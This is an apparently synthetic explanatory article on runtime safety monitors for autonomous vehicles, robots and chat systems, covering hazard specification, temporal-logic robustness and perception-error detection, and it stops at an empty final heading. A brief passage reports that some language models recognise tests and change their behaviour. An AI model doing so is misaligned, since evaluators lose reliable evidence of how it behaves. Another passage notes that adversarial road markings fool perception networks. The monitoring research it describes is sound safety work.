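# Runtime Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Vehicles, Robots and Conversational AI, and How Far Its Methods Transfer

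## What a runtime monitor does in a car, a robot and a chat system

A runtime monitor is a component that watches an AI system while it operates, scores how unsafe its behaviour is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit. Engineers build these monitors for driverless cars, robots and chat systems such as ChatGPT. For a language model, the monitor and the response it triggers are together usually called a guardrail. The vehicle, robot or model being monitored is called the monitored system.

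Runtime monitors are older than modern AI. A watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when the software stops sending it a regular signal, is a simple example. Several engineering communities developed the same device under different names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for systems that interpret sensor data, lists the names safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag and emergency layer. A safety kernel is, roughly, a small piece of trusted software through which every dangerous command must pass, and a safety bag is an independent program that checks the main computer's actions against safety rules. Computer scientists use the term "runtime verification", which dates from a 2001 workshop, for checking a running program against a formally stated property. Industrial safety engineers also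 use the term "diverse monitor". Risknowlogy's *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a consultancy's guide to the technique under the electronic safety standard IEC 61508, describes it as a separately specified program that enforces a few simple rules on the main controller. The monitor can force the machine into a safe state, but it does not prove that the controller's work is correct.

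### Observe, score, compare, respond

Every monitor repeats four steps. It observes the monitored system or its surroundings, turns the observation into a score, compares the score with a threshold, and triggers a response if the score is above the threshold.

Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not collide with a person. The monitor observes the robot's speed *v* and its distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. If the brakes can slow the robot at a rate *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so the monitor can use *v*²/2*a* − *d* as its score. Above zero, the robot can no longer stop in time, so a designer would set the threshold somewhat below zero to leave a margin. The robot brakes when the score crosses that threshold.

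In harder tasks, this scheme fails at the second step. A laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a car, so a vehicle that followed the factory rule would stop for everything it sensed. A camera image contains the missing information, but no one can write a formula that detects from the pixels that a person is about to step out. The score then has to come from a trained model, or from signs that the monitored model is going wrong, so it is an estimate and can be wrong.

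A runtime monitor can raise an alarm in a safe case, which is a false alarm, or fail to raise one in an unsafe case, which is a missed detection. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of unsafe cases that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates, so a designer who wants fewer missed detections from the same monitor must accept more false alarms.

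The burden of false alarms depends on the base rate, which is how often unsafe cases occur. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 99% of unsafe conversations but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of a million conversations, it catches 99 of the 100 unsafe ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

### Why training and testing leave a gap

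Training shapes how a system behaves before anyone uses it, and testing measures that behaviour on cases chosen in advance. A monitor works on the case happening now. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, therefore treats monitoring as an extension of testing into operation.

Good specification and thorough testing can do much to make conventional software safe, but both are less effective for learned systems. A neural network learns to detect pedestrians from labelled examples, and no document defines a pedestrian in terms an engineer could check the network against. The network has millions or billions of parameters, so gaps in what it has learned are very hard to find by inspection. It can also be wrong with high confidence. A classifier's confidence score comes from a normalisation step that makes its outputs add up to one,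 and Ferreira and colleagues warn against reading it as a real probability.

Systems also meet conditions nobody tested. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, explains why more test data does not simply close this gap. Compared pixel by pixel, every camera image is far from every other, so it is hard to define which situations a set of images covers. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system meets in operation and the data its builders used. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that then meets people in winter clothes. Naveed and colleagues separately treat concept drift, in which the world changes so that the same input calls for a different answer.

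The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards permit for critical subsystems. The two figures are in different units, since the first counts misread images, many of which do no harm, and the second is a rate for a whole subsystem. Even so, the gap is far too large for better training alone to close.

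Language models have similar problems. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long conversation, so ChatGPT might point to a crisis line at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes more generally that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can also distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour to match. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release.

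A runtime monitor does not replace training and testing. At runtime the correct answer is usually missing, as Naveed and colleagues point out, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs such as an unfamiliar input, which does not always lead to an error. A learned monitor also has the weaknesses of any learned system. Ferreira and colleagues cite a retest in which several detection methods gave unsatisfactory results after doing well in their original papers.

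### Three cases

**A car and a pedestrian.** On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, says the empty car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone when she crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes the driving system as a whole, without mentioning a separate monitor, but the system's response can still be divided into the four steps. The sensors detected the child as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV. The software then had to estimate whether her path and the car's would meet, treat that risk as high enough to act on, and brake.

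Waymo reports that the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so braking had cut it by roughly seven-eighths. The girl reported minor injuries. Waymo also estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If detection was as quick as Waymo reports, a faster alarm would have helped little because the car had too little road left to stop. A warning before the child appeared might have helped. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A monitor that estimated the chance of a hidden child could have slowed the car before anyone appeared, but it would also slow cars outside many schools where no child steps out. The car stopped in the traffic lane, and a remote worker later gave it directions to the curb.

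**A robot hand and a slipping object.** *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects when a grasped object starts to slide. Each fingertip carries a grid of pressure sensors and an accelerometer that picks up the vibration of sliding. A neural network uses the last quarter-second of both signals to classify the current moment as no contact, contact without slip, or slip, and it does this 240 times a second. The predicted class serves as the threshold, so the fingers press inward when the class is slip.

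In tests on a two-jaw gripper, the monitor caught 76% of slips within 23.1 milliseconds and wrongly marked fewer than 1.6% of sensor readings as slip. The unit of counting matters because at 240 readings a second, 1.6% would be almost four wrong readings a second if the errors were spread evenly. Yet in 100 trials on a robot hand, in which people pulled at the held object, the monitor detected every slip and raised no false alarms. The hand kept its grip in 95 trials. In the other five, the response failed because the fingers held a cable near the edge of the sensor, and pressing inward pushed it out.

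A person's grip tightens by reflex about 70 milliseconds after a sudden pull, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026). The robotic system in *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) detected slip in about 20 milliseconds, but its sensor data travelled in chunks, and the full response took 100 to 400 milliseconds, slower than the human reflex. *SAFE* (2026) notes that increasing the grip force too much can break the object.

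**A chat user in distress.** A user's messages might move over some weeks from trouble at work to hopelessness, followed by a question that would look ordinary from anyone else. A monitor that scores each message alone would find nothing wrong with that question. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy at the first step, observation. A model writes short factual notes on earlier safety-relevant exchanges, and the system keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses these notes when a serious concern arises, and may then calm the conversation, withhold harmful details or steer the user towards help.

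A second, slower response involves other people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and encourages the user to contact them first. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decide whether to send a brief notice that leaves out what the user wrote. The human review acts as a second monitor with a stricter threshold, which is appropriate because a false alarm would disclose something very private.

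### How the settings differ

| | Driverless car | Robot arm or hand | Chat system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to respond | Often a second or less once a pedestrian appears | Tens of milliseconds for a slip; longer for a task that is slowly going wrong | Seconds before a reply appears; up to an hour or so where people review; weeks for a gradual pattern |
| What the monitor can observe | The road scene and the car's own motion, but nothing behind a parked vehicle | Touch, force, joint positions, camera images | The user's words and the model's replies, sometimes the model's internal values, but not the user's actual circumstances |
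| Who is harmed | Passengers and other road users | Mostly the object or the task; people, if they share the space | The user, or someone the user may hurt |
| Whether the harm can be undone | Injury often cannot | A dropped part can often be picked up; a broken one or an injured person is another matter | A wrongly refused reply can be supplied later; self-harm or violence may be irreversible |
| Whether stopping is safe | Not always: a stopped car can block traffic or be hit from behind | Often, though a hand that lets go drops its load | Technically easy, but silence can leave a person in crisis without help |

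As the first row shows, a large language model that takes two seconds to assess a conversation is fast enough for chat but too slow to help a robot holding a slipping cup. Cars and robots have an advantage in the second row because their sensors can measure distance and force, which have known relations to harm, whereas no sensor measures despair. The last row shows that the classic industrial response, cutting the power and waiting, isn't fully safe in any of the three settings. Engineers therefore have to design a separate fallback for each, which is the more cautious behaviour that takes over after an alarm.

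Monitors in all three systems can use an activation probe wherever the system runs a neural network. As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. In the simplest form, it multiplies each activation *h* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results to get a score. Its builders find the weights from recorded cases they have labelled safe or unsafe. The probe needs little extra computation because the network has already computed the activations, but its users need access to the network's internals. Choosing the layer is also difficult. Ferreira and colleagues found that different layers and methods do best on different datasets in vision networks, and researchers have not agreed on guidelines.

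### What might carry over

A car, a robot and a chat system all need a monitor that observes, scores, compares and responds, so a solution to part of this problem in one field may be useful in the others. Whether it is depends on what is transferred, and four things that could be transferred are easily confused.

The architecture consists of a monitor separate from the system it monitors, a threshold and a response. It transfers most easily because it assumes little about the domain. The method is the procedure for building the monitor, such as training a probe on labelled failures or setting a threshold from held-out data. A method can transfer only to domains where the data it needs is available, so one that needs thousands of recorded failures is of little use where failures are rare or dangerous to stage.

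The trained monitor includes its learned weights and its threshold. Jian and colleagues tested a modest transfer of one by moving their slip detector, without retraining, from the gripper to a robot hand with the same type of sensor. With two fingers, the typical delay doubled from about 6 to 12.5 milliseconds, and false positives stayed low. With three fingers, the delay reached about 21 milliseconds, and the share of readings wrongly marked as slip doubled to 3.1%. This is a respectable result for a transfer between similar devices, but a trained monitor often cannot run at all in a distant domain. In a chat system, for example, the slip detector would have no fingertip sensor to read.

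The last element is the evidence that a monitor works well enough, such as test results, operating records and the safety case that a regulator accepts. This evidence applies to a particular use, even when the monitor itself can be used elsewhere. The National Academies say that tolerable risk depends on the combination of application, environment and exposed people, and that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial and military service. Road vehicles, railways and aviation software each have their own safety standard. A carmaker that borrowed a well-tested monitor from a robotics laboratory would still have to show how often the monitor fails to detect a child on roads and at road speeds.

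## Stating what counts as unsafe

A monitor can compare a score with a threshold only after someone has decided what the score should measure. That decision usually starts with a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Ferreira and colleagues describe a project that used HAZOP-UML, a method in which analysts go through diagrams of how people and a robot interact and consider what would happen if a step came too late, went too far or did not happen. The analysis produces aims in ordinary language, such as "the robot platform must not collide with a human".

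Engineers then turn each aim into a low-level requirement, a formal statement about the system's state in which the monitor can observe every quantity. The factory robot's rule, which compares braking distance with the distance measured by the laser, meets both conditions only because its designers replaced "human" with "any obstacle". The replacement is safe, and the extra stops it causes are usually acceptable in a factory.

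The emergency braking system of a car on a public road needs two requirements, as Ferreira and colleagues point out: a full stop for a pedestrian and a slight slowing for a moving vehicle. Both have to refer to the output of the model that recognises pedestrians as well as to speeds and distances. Hazard analysis can still narrow what a monitor has to check. In work that the survey cites, errors in a car's obstacle detector were dangerous only at certain combinations of speed and distance, so a monitor could concentrate on those. Most researchers have instead built monitors that check whether the model is wrong in general. This approach suits any system, but it treats harmless and harmful errors alike.

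### A safe distance between two cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Under RSS, a car should never cause an accident and should leave room for reasonable mistakes by others. The researchers rejected the broader aim of never being in an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic on a highway can't stop other cars from hitting it. RSS is modelled on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt someone.

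One of their rules is not to hit anyone from behind. To turn it into a distance, they assume a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow for. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and accelerates throughout that moment, then brakes as gently as the rules permit. The rear car must still stop in time, which gives a minimum gap of

*d*ₘᵢₙ = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*ₘᵢₙ − *v*_f² / 2*b*ₘₐₓ

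where *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it, *b*ₘᵢₙ is the rear car's weakest braking and *b*ₘₐₓ is the front car's strongest. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10 m at its original speed and 0.4 m more by accelerating, which brings it to 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The minimum gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. A monitor can subtract the measured gap from this minimum and raise an alarm when the result rises above zero.

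RSS also specifies how the rear car must respond when the gap becomes too short. After its response time, it must brake at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped until then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous episodes that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*ₘₐₓ. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for motion along the lane in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The paper also derives monitors from the formal model to measure whether simulated cars move as the model assumes. This check is needed because the proof applies to real cars only while they behave like the model.

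The required gap depends heavily on the constants. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 m, and a follower 43 m behind is 5 m too close in the worst case. If instead the follower is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² rather than 4, the required gap falls to about 14 m. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly raises the gap to 68 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption. The following car cannot measure how hard the car ahead is able to brake, so they want regulators to set the values, which determine what one driver may assume about another. The formula is ordinary mechanics, but using it requires first deciding how much caution is reasonable.

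### A safe distance between a robot and a person

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets out a similar calculation for robots that share a workspace with people. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person comes closer than the protective separation distance:

*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

The first three terms cover movement and the last three are margins. The table gives their values for a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and takes another 0.3 s to stop. The margins are plausible values for a depth camera, based on measurements in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025).

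| Term | What it allows for | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| *S*ᵣ | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| *C* | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection | Covered by *Z*_d for a depth camera | 0 m |
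| *Z*_d | Error in the person's measured position | Measured | 0.15 m |
| *Z*ᵣ | Error in the robot's own position | Measured | 0.01 m |

Movement accounts for 0.89 m, and the margins bring the total to 1.05 m. The braking term uses 0.5 m/s, the robot's average speed as it slows steadily. Using the full speed would add 0.15 m. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) also used the average speed in *Safe physical HRI* and acknowledged that this is slightly less cautious than the specification.

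Their own robot took 0.43 s to stop and needed 1.17 m. They had to add an allowance because their camera software located points such as the nose and the wrist, and the rest of the body extends beyond them. This increased the stopping distance to between 1.28 and 1.38 m, depending on which parts of the person and the robot were nearest each other.

The person's movement is the largest term, so slow detection adds substantially to the distance required. In the worked example, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m. Bricher and Müller found that the delay in detecting a person with a neural network and slowing the robot could require an allowance of up to 1.4 m for the person's movement alone.

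The specification also permits power and force limiting, which defines unsafe differently. A moving robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. Svarny and colleagues calculated the speed limit for a blow to the chest. Over a contact area of 1 cm², the pressure limit corresponds to a force of 240 N. They treated the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, and the colliding masses of person and robot as equivalent to a single mass of about 9.2 kg. The highest permissible speed is then 240 / √(9.2 × 25,000), or 0.50 m/s, and they ran the robot at 0.42 m/s to be cautious.

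The two definitions can lead to different behaviour at the same distance, since one forbids a contact that the other allows. Svarny and colleagues combined them. As they apply it, the specification rules out contact with the head, so their fastest arrangement slowed the robot when any tracked part of the body came near and stopped it only for the head. This saves time in production but requires the monitor to distinguish the head from other parts of the body.

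### Rules about time

Both distances apply to a single moment, but many rules concern order or duration. Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation that *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) credits to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a limit, such as "speed is below 0.1 m/s". Engineers combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", and use time operators such as "always", "until" and "at some point in the next five seconds" to specify when the statements must hold.

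Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, give a stop-sign rule in this form. In words, whenever the car is passing a stop line at a stop sign and no traffic light applies, it must earlier have stood still in front of the line for the whole required period.

A monitor is more useful when it gives a number instead of a yes or no. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) describes how to compute such a number, called the robustness. The statement "*x* is below *c*" has robustness *c* − *x*, which is positive when the statement is true and grows as *x* moves further below *c*. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the lower of the two parts' values, because the combined statement fails if either part does, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest value over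 the period, and "at some time" takes the highest.

Suppose that standing still means moving at less than 0.1 m/s and that the required period is three seconds. A driver creeps up to the line without quite stopping, and the lowest peak speed in any three-second stretch is 0.4 m/s. Requiring the driver to stand still for the whole period means taking the lowest margin in each stretch, and "at some earlier time" means taking the highest of those, so the result is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. If the other conditions hold by wider margins, the whole rule has a robustness of −0.3, and the driver has broken it by 0.3 m/s. Low values indicate danger, so a monitor that raises an alarm on high scores has to reverse the sign.

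Donzé and colleagues prove that a positive score means the behaviour satisfies the rule and a negative score means it breaks the rule. They also prove that when the score is positive, any other recording that differs from the measured one by less than the score at every moment satisfies the rule too. For example, if a car is 46 m behind another and needs a gap of 43.2 m, its score is 2.8 m. It still satisfies the rule if the measured gap is wrong by less than 2.8 m, as long as the speeds are right. Engineers can therefore compare the score directly with the error they expect from their sensors.

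However, the ordinary score ignores where the vehicle is heading. A car half a metre inside its lane gets the same value whether it is driving parallel to the marking or drifting towards it. In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) replaced the distance with a forecast. They generated 1,000 possible paths for the car over the next 1.5 seconds and based the score on how often a statement that is true now stayed true. The simulation was too slow to run while driving, so they trained a regression model to predict its result in less than 5 milliseconds on average. The formal rule still determines whether the score is positive or negative, but the score's size is now a learned estimate.

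Someone also has to write the formulas. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, observes that industrial requirements are overwhelmingly in natural language, and that translating them into temporal logic is laborious and error-prone. Language models can draft the formulas, but Ferrando argues that these drafts need formal validation before anyone relies on them. Translation errors are especially awkward because even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce the wrong rule.

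### Written policies for conversation

For a chat system, the specification usually stays in natural language. Developers write a content policy that lists kinds of harm, defines each one and gives examples of what does and does not count. People apply the policy by labelling conversations, and a model can do so by reading the policy alongside the conversation. Developers can also generate training examples for a classifier from a document of principles for a model's behaviour, which some call a constitution.

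A policy might forbid "instructions that would help someone injure themselves". Anyone applying it has to decide whether a table of drug interactions counts as instructions, and whether repeating the warning on a medicine packet helps anyone do harm. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller may come from a nurse or from someone who said an hour earlier that they felt hopeless. Adding examples to the policy settles some of these cases, but users will keep raising new ones.

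Some conversational rules can be applied without judgement. Ferrando distinguishes syntactic monitoring, which looks for forbidden words or patterns, from semantic monitoring, which enforces constraints on meaning. A list of forbidden phrases is as easy to check as the distance to an obstacle, but like the factory robot's rule on a public road, it would intervene when there is no danger. For example, it would block a crisis-line volunteer's question about how to respond to a caller if the question contained a forbidden phrase. Unlike the laser rule, it can also miss real danger, because a person in distress may use none of the listed phrases.

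When a rule depends on meaning, even experts apply it differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians agreed in 71 to 77% of cases when judging whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. Two people choosing between the two labels at random would agree half the time.

This disagreement limits how accurately anyone can measure a monitor. Suppose every reply has a correct verdict, and two experts make mistakes equally often and independently of each other. If they agree 74% of the time, each must be right about 85% of the time. A perfect monitor graded against one of them would appear wrong on about 15% of replies. Grading against the majority verdict of several experts would reduce that apparent error rate. It would not help where the experts hold different views of good care, because there may be no single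 correct verdict.

### Whether a specification can move between domains

The logical form of a rule transfers easily. An engineer could write, in signal temporal logic, that whenever a user expresses suicidal intent, the next reply must offer help and must leave out details of methods. "Whenever" and "next" work as they do for a car at a stop line. The basic statements are harder to transfer, because "the gap is above 43 m" can be checked by comparing a sensor reading with a limit, while "the user expresses suicidal intent" needs a person or a trained model to judge it. A later section covers attempts to give conversational rules graded scores.

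The guarantee that Donzé and colleagues proved would still hold for such a rule, but it would apply only to the judge's scores. If a reply clears the limit by 0.3, an error smaller than 0.3 in the judge's score would not change the verdict. An engineer can look up or measure a distance sensor's likely error in metres, but a judge's score has no physical unit, and a small change of wording might move it by more than 0.3.

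Physical rules have this problem too. The stop-sign rule applies only if the car is at a stop sign, and on a real road a camera and a neural network may have to establish that. If the network misses the sign, the monitor treats the "if" part of the rule as false and records the rule as satisfied by a wide margin, even though the car drives through without stopping. A rule to brake for pedestrians fails in the same way when the detector does not recognise the pedestrian, however exact the braking formula is.

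The separation distance for robots has the same weakness. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* points out that the object approaching a robot may be a person, another robot or an automated guided vehicle. A laser scanner treats them all alike. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to detect people specifically, and their best method shortened a screw-tightening task by more than 15% compared with a scanner. However, one of the methods they tested could not detect a person in certain poses. A robot that relies on it would then have no distance to compare with the limit and may keep moving at full speed. They tested one person on one task and describe the system as a feasibility study, so the time saved elsewhere may differ.

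A missed pedestrian still differs in an important way from a missed piece of harmful advice, because an independent instrument can establish whether a person stood in front of the robot. Bricher and Müller attached 25 markers to their subject and compared the networks' estimates with measurements from a motion-capture system. The depth error for body parts stayed within about 15 cm at distances below 4 m, but exceeded half a metre for some parts at 6 m. An engineer can use such a figure as *Z*_d in the formula, or prevent the robot from relying on the camera at long range.

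No instrument can measure whether advice is harmful in the way that motion capture measures movement. A verdict can only be checked against other people's judgement, and clinicians who read the same reply disagree about a quarter of the time. Physical rules also involve judgement, such as how hard a driver may expect the car ahead to brake. But once a regulator has set that value at 8 m/s², any two engineers who use the same inputs will calculate the same following distance of 43 m.

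## Detecting errors in what a vehicle perceives

A vehicle's perception model is the neural network that interprets its camera images. A monitor has to detect this network's errors from indirect signs. The image may differ from those the network was trained on, the network's output may conflict with data from another sensor, or the scene may resemble earlier ones in which the network failed.

### Threats and places to look

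Ferreira and colleagues sort the inputs that cause perception errors into four threats, including ordinary errors and novelties. Ordinary errors occur on images similar to the training data. At the time of their survey, the best network on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, got about 9% of images wrong. A novelty is an object that fits none of the network's categories, such as a dog on the road when the network has no category for dogs. The network cannot classify such an object correctly, so running it again doesn't help.

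A distribution shift leaves the categories valid but changes how things look. Fog, darkness, a failing camera sensor or an overturned truck can cause one. Image processing or a backup sensor may help with the fog or the faulty camera, but the truck looks just as odd through a second camera. A later section covers language models that judge odd scenes. The remaining threat is deliberate tampering, such as painting black lines on a road so that a network mistakes them for lane markings. Ferreira and colleagues warn that such attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too.

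A monitor can look for these threats in three places.

| Position | What the monitor examines | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Noise, brightness, or how well another network can rebuild the image | Works with any perception model, even one bought as a sealed component | Finds odd images, which the model may handle well |
| Internal values | How far the activations lie from those recorded in training | Reflects how this particular model processes the image | Needs access to the model, and the best layer varies |
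| Output | Confidence scores, or contradictions between results | Covers the information the car will act on | Holds less detail, so the monitor needs other context |

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that European aviation guidance makes the same division. It finds established monitors for the input and output but none for the internal values, and proposes one. Engineers first identify the internal features on which the landing system's predictions rely. If those features are absent when the system processes a new image, the monitor discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the system's confidence is high.

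### Rebuilding the camera image

SelfOracle, a monitor that Stocco and Calzana (2019) describe in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, works on the input. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on sunny driving rebuilds a sunny road well and a rainy night badly. The monitor's score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image:

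*e* = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where *x*ᵢ is one colour value of one pixel, *x*′ᵢ is the rebuilt value and *N* is the number of values in the image.

Stocco and Calzana set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve suited to quantities that are always positive, to the scores from normal driving. In their example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average score of 0.038. The designer then chooses an acceptable false alarm rate and sets the threshold at the score that normal driving exceeds that often. A false alarm rate of 5% gives a threshold of about 0.056, and 1% gives about 0.065. On the road, the monitor averages the last few scores so that a single odd frame does not set off the alarm.

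SelfOracle was tested in a simulator with three driving networks, on three tracks, in rain, snow, fog and changing light. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With the alarm threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, one version of SelfOracle's autoencoder detected 77% of these events. Its actual false alarm rate was 4.6% in normal conditions but 11.9% in altered weather. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, was 28%. Setting the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate reduced the actual rate in altered weather to 5.2%, but also reduced the detection rate to 56%.

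Alarms could come up to six seconds ahead, but Stocco and Calzana advise caution about that figure. They had made the weather worsen gradually, so an early alarm may have been a response to the rain rather than to what the car was about to do. Ferreira and colleagues point out a more general weakness of the method. The autoencoder and the driving network may learn different features from the same images, so the autoencoder can reconstruct a scene poorly even when the driving network handles it easily.

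### Measuring distance between internal values

A monitor that uses the perception model's own activations avoids that mismatch. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, allowing for the cloud's shape. Ferreira and colleagues credit this use to a 2018 paper by Lee and others.

Engineers run the trained network on its training images and record the activations of a chosen layer. For each category, such as "pedestrian", they calculate the average activations *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, a table of how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. For a new image with activations *x*, the squared distance is

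*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

The inverse matrix *Σ*⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary a lot. The monitor calculates the distance to every category and uses the smallest as its score.

Suppose the layer has only two activations. Among pedestrians each has a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise together. If a new image deviates from the average by *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

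*D*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36

An image with both activations 2 above average has *D*² = 1.6/0.36, so its distance *D* is 2.1. An image with one activation 2 above average and the other 2 below has *D*² = 14.4/0.36, so its distance is 6.3. The straight-line distance from the average is 2.8 for both images. But if pedestrians' activations follow a bell curve, about one ordinary pedestrian in nine has a larger *D* than the first image, and about two in a billion have a larger *D* than the second. A threshold of *D* = 3 would flag about 1% of ordinary pedestrians.

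Real layers are much larger. A layer with 512 activations has a covariance matrix with more than 130,000 separate entries to estimate, so engineers often compress the activations first. The activations for a category may also form several clusters, and a single average then describes none of them well. Robot monitors use the same distance, as the next section describes.

### Looking for contradictions

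A monitor of the output can compare two results that should agree. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), includes a check that uses two cameras side by side. An object appears *fB*/*Z* pixels further left in the right-hand camera's image than in the left-hand camera's, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *Z* is the distance to the object.

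Suppose a vehicle's stereo cameras are 0.5 m apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The detector finds a pedestrian 20 m away at column 640 of the left image. The same person should appear 25 pixels further left in the right image, at column 615. If the detector finds nobody there, and nothing blocks that camera's view, it has either missed a person in the right image or falsely detected one in the left. The mismatch justifies an alarm, although it doesn't show which of these errors occurred.

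A similar check compares successive frames. A tracker follows each object through the video, and a track that breaks off suggests a missed detection. A car travelling at 15 m/s and taking ten images a second moves only 1.5 m between images, so a pedestrian who goes undetected for one frame and is then detected again was probably there throughout.

These checks fail when the same error occurs on both sides of the comparison. A detector might miss 5% of pedestrians in each of two cameras' images. If the errors are independent, it misses only 0.25% of pedestrians in both images. If it misses the same people in both, perhaps because they use wheelchairs and few wheelchairs appeared in the training images, that figure is 5% and the monitor finds no contradiction.

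A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has different weaknesses from a camera, so it can help check what a neural network detects in camera images. Rahman and colleagues describe a monitor that finds the road's edges from lidar measurements and compares them with the area the network has labelled as road. The comparison works because both describe the road's geometry. Lidar can also help confirm that something is standing in the road, but it is much less useful for checking whether the network was right to label that object a cyclist.

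An ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, can check that kind of label. The monitor's score is how much the networks disagree. The networks have to be accurate and make different mistakes. Five networks of the same size need about five times the computation of one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

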